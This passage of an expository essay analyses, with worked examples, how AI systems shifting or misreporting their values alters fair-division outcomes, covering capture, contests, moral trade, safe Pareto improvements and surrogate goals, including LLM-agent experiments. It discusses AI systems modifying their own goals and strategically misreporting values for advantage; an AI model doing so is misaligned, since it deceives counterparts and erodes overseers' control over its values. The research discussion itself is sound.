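The maximum total value, M, is 1.3 for this pair, so Nash-welfare division was 0.05 below it. The shortfall came from the sixth of A that system 2 held, which was worth 0.15 to system 1 and only 0.1 to system 2. System 2 needed that sixth to reach one half, so a fair division couldn't give it to system 1. When system 2 stops wanting A, the sixth goes to the party that values it more, and the sum reaches M. In general the shortfall is

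(1 − 1/(2*b*)) · (*a* − *b*),

which is the fraction of A that system 2 holds, multiplied by the difference between the two systems' values for A. It disappears when *b* is 1/2, because system 2 then holds none of A, and when *a* equals *b*, because A is then worth the same to both. The most it can ever be is about 0.086, when system 1 wants only A and system 2 values A at about 0.71.

Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, in *The efficiency of fair division*, study how far a fair division must fall short of the highest possible sum of the parties' values. For two parties, they prove that the highest sum is at most 8 − 4√3, or about 1.072, times the sum in the best proportional division. Their worst case has the same form as the standard example. One party wants only the first of two regions, and the other values that region at √3 − 1, or about 0.732. The highest sum is 1.268, but the second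 party must get some of the first region to reach the one half that proportionality requires, which lowers the sum to 1.183.

With two parties and two regions, Nash-welfare division gives the highest sum of any proportional division. Moving more of the contested region to the party that values it more would raise the sum, but it would leave the other party with less than half of its total value. So no change of values here can raise the sum of the original values by more than about 7.2%. In the standard example, the sum rose by 4%.

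With many parties, a shift can release much more value. *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2019) reports that, for divisible goods, the worst-case ratio between the highest sum and the sum under Nash-welfare division grows in proportion to the square root of the number of parties. An example from Caragiannis and colleagues, with three regions and nine parties, helps explain why. Three parties each want only one region, a different one for each, and the other six value all three regions equally. The highest sum is 3, when each region goes to the party that wants only that region. Nash-welfare division gives those three parties 1/3 each and the other six 1/9 each, for a sum of about 1.67. If there were also a fourth region that was almost worthless to everyone, and the six came to want only that, the sum by original values would rise to nearly 3, but each of the six would go from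 1/9 to almost nothing.

The sum doesn't always rise when a system moves toward the region its rival wants less. If system 1 had moved to B in the standard example, system 2 would have got all of A, worth 0.6 to it, and system 1 would have got B, worth 0.1 by its original values. The sum would have fallen from 1.25 to 0.7, because A would have gone to the system that valued it less. The sum can also rise when a party moves toward its rival's values. Adsul and colleagues give an example with three goods and two buyers, with budgets of 7 and 3. When the poorer buyer acts on the richer one's values, it gets half of a good worth 2.5 to it and 2 to its rival. The richer buyer's payoff falls from 8 to 7 and the poorer one's rises from 7 to 8.25, so the sum rises from 15 to 15.25. In each case, whether the sum rises or falls depends on whether pieces move to the party that values them more.

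The sum also treats a tenth of everything system 1 wants as equal to a tenth of everything system 2 wants. If system 2's values counted double, its loss in the standard example would be 0.2 and system 1's gain would still be 0.15, so the same shift would lower the sum. The product would still fall by 4%.

### A third system

With two systems, only system 1 can benefit from system 2's loss, but with three, a shift can help one rival and hurt another. Suppose again that X wants only A, Y wants only B and Z values both equally, so that their shares are worth 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Z then raises its value for B to 0.7, which is specialization with respect to X and imitation with respect to Y. A now costs 1 and B costs 2, and Z spends its whole budget on B. X gets all of A, a gain of 50%, while Y gets half of B, a loss of 25%. Z gets the other half of B, which is worth 0.35 by its adopted values and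 0.25 by its original ones.

Thomson (1999), in *Welfare-domination under preference-replacement*, examines a requirement that would rule this out, namely that when one party's preferences change, the others should all gain or all lose. He defends it as a form of solidarity, since the others deserve neither credit nor blame for the change. He also proves that, across the standard range of economic preferences, no rule that always produces efficient and envy-free divisions can satisfy this requirement.

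Losing interest in a contested region also differs from leaving the division. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai prove that when a party leaves a Nash-welfare division, none of the remaining parties ends up worse off. If Z left, X and Y would each get everything they want. But if Z stays and wants something, it has to spend its unit of money, and in this example it can spend it only on A and B.

Z can move its spending to a region that nobody else wants. Suppose there is such a region, C, and Z values A, B and C at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. X and Y start with shares worth 0.74 each, and Z with one worth 1/3. If Z shifts to valuing C at 0.8 and A and B at 0.1 each, every region costs 1, so X gets all of A and Y gets all of B, a gain of 35% each. Z gets only C, which is worth 0.8 by its adopted values but 0.1 by its original ones, 70% less than its starting share.

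## Value change that captures a rival's share

A system can also gain, by its original values, from shifting its values toward what its rival wants. In the standard example, suppose that system 2 raises its value for A from 0.6 to just under system 1's value of 0.9. By the two-region formulas, the worth of system 1's share falls from 0.75 to 0.9/1.8 = 0.5, a loss of a third. The worth of system 2's share, by its original values, rises from 0.5 to 1 − 0.6/1.8, or about 0.667, a gain of a third. The sum falls from 1.25 to about 1.17 and the product from 0.375 to about 0.33.

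System 2 gains through prices. As it comes to want A more, the price of A rises from 1.2 to 1.8 and the price of B falls from 0.8 to 0.2. System 1 spends its whole budget on A either way, but its share of A falls from five sixths to five ninths. System 2 is still the only buyer of B, a region that system 1 hardly wants, so it gets all of B for 0.2 and has 0.8 left to spend on A, which buys four ninths of it.

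This also works when the two parties initially want different things. In an example from Adsul and colleagues, two buyers have 10 units of money each. The first values two goods at 10 and 3, and the second values them at 3 and 10. If both act on these values, each good costs 10 and each buyer gets all of its favorite, for a payoff of 10. If the first buyer instead acts as if its values were 5 and 15, the prices become 5 and 15. The first buyer gets all of the first good for 5 and spends its other 5 on a third of the second good, for a payoff of 11. The second buyer still gets more value per unit of money from the second good, but can now buy only two thirds of it, for a payoff of 6.67. The first buyer gains 1 from the third it took, while the second buyer loses 3.33.

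The first buyer can't do much better than this. If it pushed the price of the second good above 10/3 times that of the first, the second buyer would start buying the first good too. Just below that ratio, the first buyer's pretended values almost match the second buyer's true values, and the first buyer's payoff is about 11.05.

An imitator does badly if it moves past its rival's values. If system 2 moves to 0.95 in the standard example, it cares more about A than system 1 does. The prices are still 1.8 and 0.2, but system 1 now buys B. System 2 spends its whole budget on five ninths of A, worth 0.333 by its original values, half of what it would have got at just under 0.9. System 1's share is worth 0.5 in both cases.

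At exactly 0.9, both systems are indifferent at the market's prices, so the prices don't settle who gets B. A similar tie arises when the two buyers above both pretend to value the goods at 1 and 19, and the first buyer's payoff could then be anything from 1.58 to 11.42. Adsul and colleagues show that the first buyer can secure 11.41 by changing its reported values to 1.1 and 18.9.

### False reports and real changes

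A lie and a real change in values that produce the same numbers have the same result by the original values, but they don't leave the system equally satisfied. After system 2 imitates, its share is worth 0.667 to a liar, who still has the original values. The same share is worth only 0.5 to a system that has really come to value A at almost 0.9, because it holds less than half of the region it now cares about most. Specializing to 0.1 gave system 2 a share worth 0.4 by the original values and 0.9 by the adopted ones, so specialization is better than imitation only by the adopted values.

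Lying about values and really changing them also lead to different behavior after the division. Say system 2 has overshot to 0.95, so that it holds five ninths of A while system 1 holds B and the rest of A. If system 2 was lying, both systems would agree to swap a third of A for all of B, because this would raise system 2's share from 0.333 to 0.533 and system 1's from 0.5 to 0.7. If system 2's values have really changed, it cares so little about B that no swap can help both sides. The loss from lying is therefore partly reversible, while a real change locks in a division that was wasteful by the original values.

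A party can also get the benefit of a real change in values without changing its own, by sending a representative to negotiate. Chakravorty (2018), in *Representation in Multi-Issue Delegated Bargaining*, models two people who take turns making offers over two issues of different sizes. Each does best to appoint a representative whose preferences are as close as possible to the rival's, although in some cases a representative who shares the person's own preferences would do just as well. The representatives don't need to lie, and the people who appointed them still judge the result by their own preferences.

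### When both systems choose their values

If system 2 can choose which values to act on, so can system 1. Adsul and colleagues treat this as a game in which each buyer picks the values it will act on and judges the result by its true values. The game is in equilibrium when no buyer can gain by changing only its own choice.

With two buyers, both must act on the same valuation in any equilibrium. If only one buyer wanted some good at the current prices, it could lower its value for that good, pay less for it, and have more to spend on other goods. This remains possible until the other buyer is also on the verge of buying each good.

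In the standard example, the two systems are in equilibrium whenever both act on the same value *p* for A, with *p* anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9. By their original values, system 1's share is then worth 0.9/(2*p*) and system 2's is worth 1 − 0.6/(2*p*). At *p* = 0.6 the shares are worth 0.75 and 0.5, as in the honest market. At *p* = 0.9 they are worth 0.5 and 0.667. At *p* = 0.75 both are worth 0.6, the most that both systems can be sure of getting. Adsul and colleagues prove that with two buyers every equilibrium is Pareto-efficient by the true values, so moving from one to another always helps one buyer and hurts the other.

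They also prove that a buyer's best equilibrium outcome comes when both buyers act on the rival's true values. The rival is then indifferent among all the goods at the market's prices, so with equal budgets it gets exactly half of the total value it places on them, the least it could get by being honest. In the standard example, the market's prices match system 2's values when both systems are honest, so system 1 already gets its best equilibrium outcome and only system 2 can gain from imitation.

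With any number of buyers, the honest outcome is always an equilibrium, because the buyers can all act on a valuation that matches the honest prices. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, similarly found that when two people distort their preferences in bargaining, the division that an equal-budget market would produce from their true preferences is an equilibrium outcome under a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's.

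With three buyers, an equilibrium can be wasteful. In another example from Adsul and colleagues, the first and third buyers have 50 units of money each and value two goods at 2 and 3, while the second has 100 and values them at 4 and 9. In one equilibrium, all three act on values of 2 and 3, and their payoffs are 1.25, 7.5 and 1.25. In another, the first buyer acts as though it cared almost only about the first good, the third as though it cared almost only about the second good, and the second buyer still acts on 2 and 3. The payoffs are then 1.25, 6.75 and 1.25. The third buyer competes for the second good with the buyer that values it most, and gains nothing by doing so.

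### Limits on the damage

The market guarantees at least a proportional share to a system that keeps its values, and in the standard example imitation leaves system 1 with exactly that share.

The imitator's gain is also limited. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Incentive ratio* that no buyer can more than double its payoff by misreporting if the others' reports stay the same. They add that even this gain assumes the buyer knows everyone else's values and budgets. With only two systems and two regions, the two-region formulas limit the gain to 50%, and an example from Brânzei and colleagues comes arbitrarily close to that limit. One player wants only the first of two items, and the other values them equally. Honest play gives each player one item. If the second player acts as though the second item were almost worthless, it gets that item for almost none of its budget and also gets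 about half of the first, so its payoff rises from 0.5 to nearly 0.75.

*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* establishes the same limit of 2 for voters who divide a common budget by maximizing the product of their utilities. In its experiments, some voter could gain by misreporting in almost every case, but the gains were never large.

Brânzei and colleagues bound the collective loss when every party chooses its values strategically. They measure collective welfare by the geometric mean of the parties' true values for what they receive. For additive valuations, this mean is at most twice as high in the honest division as in an equilibrium.

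Their proof uses the fact that any party can act on its true values for the regions it would have got in the honest division and ignore the rest. When one party changes its values, the price increases add up to at most its budget. Its honest share would therefore cost it at most what that share costs at the equilibrium prices plus one extra budget. If that came to three times its budget, for example, it could still afford a third of the share. Its equilibrium share must be at least as good as what it could get this way, since otherwise it would have switched. For *n* parties with equal budgets, the honest shares cost at most *n* budgets at equilibrium prices, plus *n* extra ones. So the ratio of a party's honest value to its equilibrium value is at most 2 on average. The geometric mean of these ratios can't be higher than their average, so it is also at most 2.

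The true worst case is between about 1.44 and 2. Brânzei and colleagues get the lower figure from an example with many parties. About 37% of them each want only one region, and no two of these want the same one. Almost all the others have a region of their own that they can keep for very little money, and they spend the rest of their budgets on regions they barely value. As the number of parties grows, the first group goes from getting everything it wants to getting about 37% of it, while the second group gains almost nothing. The geometric mean drops from 1 to about 0.69.

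In the standard example, imitation lowers the geometric mean by only about 6%. The theorem covers changes that serve each party's original values, given what the others have done, but not values that drift for other reasons. If system 1 wanted only A and system 2 only B, and they swapped values, each would get the region it originally thought worthless. By the original values, the product would fall from 1 to 0.

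The factor of 2 also depends on additive valuations. If each party needs the regions in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, the worst-case factor is *n*. Brânzei and colleagues find that a different procedure, Trading Post, avoids most of this loss. Each party decides directly how much money to put on each region and gets a share of the region equal to its share of the money put on it. A party can then raise the price of a region only by spending on it. The factor remains 2 for additive valuations, but for fixed proportions it can be made arbitrarily close to 1.

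The sum of the parties' values can fall much further than their geometric mean. *The Fisher Market Game*, by Brânzei, Chen and colleagues, shows that for additive valuations, the highest possible sum can exceed the sum at the worst equilibrium by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of buyers. Strategic behavior does not cause all of this loss, because the market can fall short of the highest sum by a factor of that order even when buyers report their values honestly.

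When there are many buyers, each has little influence on prices. *Incentives for Strategic Behavior in Fisher Market Games* (Chen et al.) finds that a buyer's gain from misreporting approaches zero as the buyer becomes small relative to the market. *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency* (2015) proves that the loss in the sum or the geometric mean is at most a factor of *e*<sup>*m*/*L*</sup>, where *m* is the number of goods and *L* measures how large the market is. If *L* is fifty times *m*, the loss is about 2%. Imitation is therefore mostly a problem among a few large rivals.

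Other procedures offer less protection. *Lying in negotiations* argues that a player who knows an honest opponent's preferences can, by claiming the right preferences, get any outcome the bargaining rule could ever select. Under Nash's rule, that could leave the honest player with barely more than it would get if the talks failed. The equal-budget market is safer because it accepts only additive valuations. A system that could adopt all-or-nothing preferences, such as caring about A only if it got nearly all of it, might capture much more.

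### Telling cooperation from capture

One can tell whether a change of values is cooperative or adversarial by comparing each side's share before and after it, measuring the rival's share by the rival's values and the changer's share by the changer's original values. One can also check whether the changer's values have moved toward the rival's or away from them. Each side can gain or lose, which makes four combinations, and system 2 can produce three of them in the standard example.

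| Rival, by its own values | Changer, by its original values | Kind of change | System 2's new value for A | Rival's share | Changer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gains | loses | concession | 0.5 (away) | 0.75 to 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.40 |
| loses | gains | capture | just under 0.9 (toward) | 0.75 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| loses | loses | waste | 0.95 (toward and past) | 0.75 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.33 |
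| gains | gains | mutual gain | none | – | – |

The Nash-welfare division was already efficient by the original values, so no change of values can make both parties better off by those values. The only cooperative change left is a concession, in which the changer loses and its rival gains. Capture is adversarial because the changer gains at its rival's expense, judged by the values it gave up.

With two systems and two regions, moving away from the rival's valuation never hurts the rival in this market, and moving toward it never helps the rival. Direction is therefore a useful guide when nobody can yet work out the division, for instance because the parties will divide the stock much later. But it doesn't show whether there will be an effect or how large it will be. If system 1 lowers its value for A from 0.9 to 0.7, it moves toward system 2, yet neither share changes, because system 2's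 values were already setting the prices. But the move does protect system 1 from imitation. System 2 can now imitate it only up to just under 0.7, which would leave system 1 with a value of 0.643, measured by its original values, instead of 0.5.

When a buyer has two rivals, the same change in its values can concede to one and capture share from the other. Adsul and colleagues describe a market with two goods in which the first buyer wants almost only the first good and the third buyer almost only the second. The second buyer has as much money as the other two together and values the goods at 4 and 9. If it acts on values of 2 and 3 instead, it puts more weight on the first good, which moves it toward the first buyer and away from the third. By its true values, its own payoff rises from 6.5 to 6.75, while the first buyer's falls from 1.63 to 1.25 and the third buyer's rises from 0.72 to 0.83.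 One therefore has to apply the test to each rival separately. Since the second buyer itself gains, the third buyer's gain is a side effect of capturing part of the first buyer's share, and it would be misleading to call the change cooperative on that basis.

If the parties own the resources, one party can capture a rival's share by shifting its values away from what the rival owns. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (Polak, 2018) gives an example in which the first party owns all of one good and the second owns all of another. Each party's utility is a product of the amounts it has of the goods it needs, so a party with none of one of them has zero utility. The first party cares equally about both goods, and the second cares almost only about its own but needs a little of the first party's. If the first party acts as though it had no interest in the second good, that good's price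 falls to zero. The second party then has no income and can't buy the little it needs, and the first party ends up with everything.

If the second party puts 2% of its weight on the first good, this raises the first party's utility from 0.1 to 1 and lowers the second's from about 0.97 to 0. The example is extreme, since Polak shows that if every party owns some of each good, a party with utilities of this kind can multiply its payoff by at most the number of goods. But the example implies that losing interest in a rival's goods is safe for the rival only when its budget doesn't depend on selling them.

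A system might also promise to specialize and then not do it. Suppose that system 1 gives system 2 a tenth of its budget in return for system 2's promise to lower its value for A to 0.1. If system 2 keeps the promise, system 1 gets all of A, worth 0.9. If system 2 takes the budget but still values A at 0.6, system 1's share is worth 0.675, less than the 0.75 it would have had without the deal, and system 2's rises from 0.5 to 0.55. System 2 has then announced a concession but captured part of system 1's share. The test therefore has to use the values that determine the division, not the values a system announces.

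Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an artificial general intelligence might have reason to change what it wants in order to bargain and cooperate better. The standard example shows why a real change would be more credible than a promise. If system 2 has only promised to act on a value of 0.1 for A and still values it at 0.6, then without any payment, keeping the promise gives it a share worth 0.4, while imitating system 1 would give it 0.667, a gain of 67%. If it has actually come to value A at 0.1, acting on that value gives it 0.9, and imitating system 1 would give it 0.944, a gain of about 5%. The gain from imitation disappears completely only if A becomes worthless to system 2.

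## When a mutual shift benefits both sides by their original values

Because Nash-welfare division is efficient, no change of values can make both systems better off by the values they started with. But if the two systems would otherwise fight over the stock, the fight would use up resources, and both can gain from a change that prevents it.

### A contest over two regions

Suppose two systems each value regions A and B at 1/2, and no procedure divides the regions between them. Each system spends resources of its own, such as money or soldiers, to win them, and its chance of winning a region is its share of everything the two spend there. If it spends *x* on a region it values at *V*, and its rival spends *y*, it can expect

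*V* · *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

Spending a little more is worthwhile as long as *V* · *y*/(*x* + *y*)² is greater than 1. The systems are in the same position, so they spend the same amount, and this expression falls to 1 when *x* = *V*/4. Each therefore spends 1/8 on each region. It wins half the time, which is worth 1/4 per region, and has 1/8 left after subtracting what it spent. Over both regions, each system ends with 1/4, because the fighting used up half of the 1/2 it would have gotten from an even split.

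Now suppose that system 1 loses all interest in B and system 2 loses all interest in A, while each still values its remaining region at 1/2. Each system's values then add up to 1/2 instead of 1. This wouldn't matter in the equal-budget market, where only proportions count, but in a contest each system weighs a region's value against the resources it would use to fight for it. Neither system has any reason to fight for the region it gave up, so each wins the region it still values with a token effort and ends with 1/2.

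Each system's share is now worth 1/2 by its original values, twice as much as before. It is also worth 1/2 by the system's adopted values, because the system still values the region it kept as it did originally. By either set of values, the combined worth of the two shares rises from 1/2 to 1, and the product of their worths rises from 1/16 to 1/4.

The shift spares each system the losses from fighting, but each also gives up any chance of winning the other's region. When two systems have the same valuation, each expects *V*/4 from fighting over a region worth *V*, so fighting leaves each with a quarter of the total value. The shift therefore helps both only if each gets a region that it originally valued at more than 1/4 of the total. If both valued A at 0.9, the system left with B would fall from 0.25 to 0.1.

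When the valuations differ, a system that values a region at *v* can expect *v*³/(*v* + *w*)² from fighting over it, where *w* is the rival's value for it. In the standard example, fighting over both regions leaves system 1 with 0.328 and system 2 with 0.352. If system 1 stops valuing B and system 2 stops valuing A, they get 0.9 and 0.4, so both gain by their original values. Under Nash-welfare division, system 2 started with 0.5, so the same shift reduced its payoff to 0.4. Whether the shift is a concession or a mutual gain therefore depends on what would have happened without it.

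The size of the gain depends on how wasteful the fight would have been. If the system that committed more resources always won, two equally matched systems would compete so hard that neither could expect to gain from fighting, and getting any region without a fight would be an improvement. If winning depended more on luck, each system would commit fewer resources to the fight, and the shift would be worth less.

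### Getting the same result by agreement

The two systems can also get the same result through an agreement, without changing their values. If system 1 promises to stay out of B, system 2 promises to stay out of A, and both keep their promises, each again ends with 1/2.

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes a similar deal between two coworkers. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give both sums to Oxfam, which they both support. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

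The deal can work even if each of them overrates their own side. If each thinks their own campaign uses money twice as well as the other's, each sees the two gifts together as equivalent to giving $500 to their own campaign. Both should then accept the deal if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as in their own campaign.

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, competing for control of the future with animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. If complete victory is worth 100 to each side and the odds are even, each side's expected value is 50. A compromise in which the welfarists remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the ones the ecologists care about least, such as insects, might give each side a guaranteed 60.

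The race in this example uses up no resources, so the gain must come from differences in what the two sides want or from a dislike of risk. Tomasik notes that two risk-neutral factions that want completely incompatible things gain nothing by sharing the resources instead of gambling for them. In the contest above, the two systems are risk-neutral and want exactly the same things, but they still gain from an agreement because fighting uses up resources.

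Some value systems might prefer to gamble. Tomasik's example is an agent that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. It would prefer a 50% chance of getting all matter to a guarantee of half, because half would be worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole.

A bargain can also divide the regions more finely than a complete loss of interest can. In the standard example, the two systems could agree on the Nash-welfare division, which gives them 0.75 and 0.5. Both would do better than if they fought, and system 2 would get more than the 0.4 that B alone is worth to it. If the systems can rely on each other's promises, they have little reason to change their values.

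### When nobody can enforce the promise

Suppose the two systems have promised to stay out of each other's regions but still value both. Each commits only a token amount to its own region, so the other could take that region by committing very little. The table shows what systems 1 and 2 get, in that order.

| | System 2 keeps its promise | System 2 breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 keeps its promise | 1/2, 1/2 | almost 0, almost 1 |
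| System 1 breaks it | almost 1, almost 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Each system does better by breaking its promise, whatever the other does, so they end up fighting again. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A system that has really lost interest in B gains nothing by breaking its promise, because B is worth nothing to it and taking it would still require resources, so no court or police force is needed to enforce the promise.

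Ord suggests several ways to make a promise hold. The parties can check on each other and end the deal if one of them cheats, or they can each put money in escrow and forfeit it if they break their word. Ord says trust is a particular problem for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Under most forms of consequentialism, a party should break a deal if nobody can enforce it and nobody's reputation is at stake. The same applies to value systems based only on how the regions are used.

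Promises may be hardest to enforce over very long distances. Tomasik considers a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light-years across. Representatives from its edge would need 55 million years to reach the center, and news of their decisions would take as long to return. It is also unclear who could stop a distant galaxy from destroying inspectors sent there. Tomasik thinks it would be easiest to divide things up before anyone leaves, but points out that a permanent settlement requires agents whose goals stay the same for billions of years. A mutual shift of values also depends on stable goals, because conflict could resume if either system came to want the other's region.

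Changing values also doesn't solve a second trust problem that Ord describes. In another of his examples, Victoria, a vegetarian, agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if her friend Paul stops eating meat. She has to trust that Paul wasn't about to stop anyway, and no contract can guarantee that. Someone might even start eating meat hoping others would pay him to stop. Similarly, a system could take up an interest in a region just to have something to give up.

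### Giving delegates different goals

Both sides can also keep their own values and change the goals of whoever acts for them. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates this with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each country appoints a representative to decide whether to claim the desert and whether to send an army. If both send armies to claim it, they fight a devastating war.

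If the representatives share their countries' goals, both will raise armies, since an armed country can invade an unarmed one. The countries instead tell their representatives not to raise armies, and to treat a clash between two unarmed claims as though it were a war. The table lists Aliceland's value first.

| Who claims the desert | With armies, by the countries' values | Without armies, by the representatives' new goals | Without armies, by the countries' values |
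|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that we should expect them to make the same claims, however they decide. Whenever they would have gone to war, two unarmed leaders now meet in the desert, and both countries are better off by 4. In all other cases, the outcome is the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, because neither country can end up worse off, and neither needs to know how likely a war was.

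In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each representative claims the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in sixteen and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. The new instructions raise that payoff to 1.

Each country tells its representative to follow the new goals only if the other country has given the same instruction. Without this condition, Bobbesia's representative would stay unarmed whatever Aliceland did, so Aliceland could send an army and get 5, leaving Bobbesia with −5.

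This resembles the mutual shift in the contest in that the starting point is wasteful, someone's goals change, and everyone does at least as well by the original values. But the representatives still want the desert as much as ever, and who gets it depends on the same choices. The change only affects how bad a clash is. In the contest, the systems stop wanting the same things, which settles who gets which region. So they have to agree on who will give up what, while Aliceland and Bobbesia don't have to agree on how to share the desert.

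Another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples is closer to specialization, and only one side's delegate changes its goals. Two players each send out a robot, and the robots share a resource that the second one manages. The first robot has an incentive to steal the resource, and the second robot's guarding slows both of them down. If the first player makes its robot refrain from stealing, the second robot can stop guarding. The first player also adjusts how its robot values the available projects, so that the robots choose the same projects as they would have before. Both players do better as a result.

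### Improvements without changed goals

Parties may be able to get a safe improvement while keeping their own goals and acting for themselves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study token games, in which the parties write down symbolic moves after committing to real actions and payments that depend on the result. The aim is a token game with the same structure as the real game but better payoffs.

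To keep the game's structure the same, the new payoffs must be a stretched or shifted version of the old ones. In the desert game, the three outcomes without a war give Aliceland 2, 0 and 1. In each of them the two countries' payoffs add up to 2, the highest total possible, so improving the outcome for one country would hurt the other. All three outcomes therefore have to stay as they are. But the only stretch or shift that leaves 2, 0 and 1 unchanged also leaves −3 unchanged, so the war payoff can't improve either. By Sauerberg and Oesterheld's conditions, neither payments between the countries nor agreements to destroy some of their own wealth would get around this. Changing the representatives' goals does, because the representatives can still score a clash at −3 when it is far less bad for the countries themselves.

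An outsider could help, though. Using a scheme from the same paper, the countries could replace the real dispute with a token game and sell someone a contract that pays 8 if both sides claim the desert in the game. They would never fight, but if both claimed the desert, paying out the 8 would leave each with −3, as a war would have. A buyer who expects this one time in sixteen should pay 0.5 for the contract. Splitting that equally would raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1, as the change of goals did. But the countries would have to find a buyer, and they would still bear the loss when both made a claim.

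Sauerberg and Oesterheld also compared the methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Token games with payments produced safe improvements much more often than changing the delegates' goals did. Changing goals usually works only if the game has options that nobody would normally choose, such as leaving the army at home, and many games have none. When the parties can make and enforce payments, changing goals is often not the best method.

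### Goals that draw threats away

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten it instead of something the agent really cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, while at the Center, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems. Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year.

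Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a case in which Bob might threaten to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead, and Alice may still pay to prevent it. But if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she survives.

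Like specialization, a surrogate goal moves some of an agent's concern to something that nobody else cares about. But Alice keeps all her old goals, and Bob is as likely as before to get her money. Specialization reduces competition for a region, while a surrogate goal makes the same conflict less harmful. In Nash-welfare division, a system that specializes usually gains only by its adopted values. When Bob makes the sphere, Alice loses badly by her adopted values but loses nothing by her original ones, so the case for surrogate goals depends on judging the result by the original values.

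A surrogate goal may also be less stable. Baumann discusses an objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had considered a similar idea. Once Alice cares about the sphere, threats to create it really do trouble her, so she has a reason to drop that goal or to protect it with another surrogate goal. Baumann replies that Alice could also come to care about keeping her new goals, or could follow a decision theory that chooses the best overall policy and sticks to it. This problem doesn't arise in the contest, because each system gets all of the only region it still wants and would gain nothing by changing again.

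### Obstacles and replies

Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes two main obstacles, one of which is private information. If Bob knows that killing Alice would be easier for him than making the sphere, or would do less harm to his reputation, he will still threaten to kill her. Alice can encourage him to threaten to make the sphere instead by giving in to that threat more readily, but this weakens her bargaining position. Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models the case where only the threatener knows what he would lose by carrying out each threat.

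Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk and their collaborators have since described this trade-off more exactly. They define a policy by how expensive a surrogate threat must be to carry out for it to work as well as a threat against the original goal. For example, an agent might be as likely to give in to a surrogate threat that would cost $80 to carry out as to an ordinary threat that would cost $100. A threatener would then prefer the surrogate unless it secretly knew a way to carry out the ordinary threat for less than $80. This lets the agent choose how much to concede for how much protection, though it doesn't remove the obstacle.

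The second obstacle is that a good surrogate goal produces little evidence that someone holds it. People infer what others value partly from what they do, and Alice's efforts to stay alive show that she cares about survival. If she spent money on preventing platinum spheres, Bob would believe she cared about preventing them, but she would be wasting money by her original values. If she didn't, he might think she was bluffing. Baumann suggests that designers could build AI systems whose goals are visible to everyone, so the systems wouldn't need to waste resources to prove what their goals are.

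This obstacle is smaller for specialization, because a system that no longer wants a region shows it by leaving the region alone. But its rival might suspect that it is only waiting, and keep using resources to defend the region.

The Center also proposes that an agent could keep its original goals and adopt a policy of responding to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones. If others can verify the policy, they will make the same threats against the surrogate instead. This again raises the question of enforcement, because the agent would still prefer to ignore a surrogate threat once someone has made it.

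A third difficulty is that making conflict less harmful may encourage people to risk it. If Aliceland knows a clash will be harmless, it might tell its representative to claim the desert more often. The Center distinguishes two conditions that could reassure the other side. Under the first, an agent makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the scheme. Under the second, it makes the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that its counterpart wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60% of something in every case, but would have demanded only 50% if it hadn't been counting on the scheme, meets the first condition but not the second. The Center regards it as an open question which condition is needed.

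There has been more progress on whether each side would want to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies players who act through computer programs that can read each other's code. A player can add a renegotiation step to its program, so that if the original demands clash, the programs look for an outcome that is better for both. Under mild conditions on what the players believe, each always prefers to include this step. Under similar assumptions, each player also gets at least the lowest payoff it could have in any efficient outcome. One of these assumptions, which the Center wants to examine further, is that the others won't bargain harder against a player just because it is willing to renegotiate.

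### Surrogate goals in language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) reports the first experiments on surrogate goals in language models. The experiments use 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the user of an AI agent, and the agent has to choose whether to give in. Each scenario has an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on negative ads about the user's business, and a surrogate threat, in which the threatener would burn the same amount of its own money. The aim was to make the model give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it originally gave in to the ordinary one.

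The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired responses. The third used three prompts in sequence, which had the model check whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version. The fourth was the same, except that the researchers also fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

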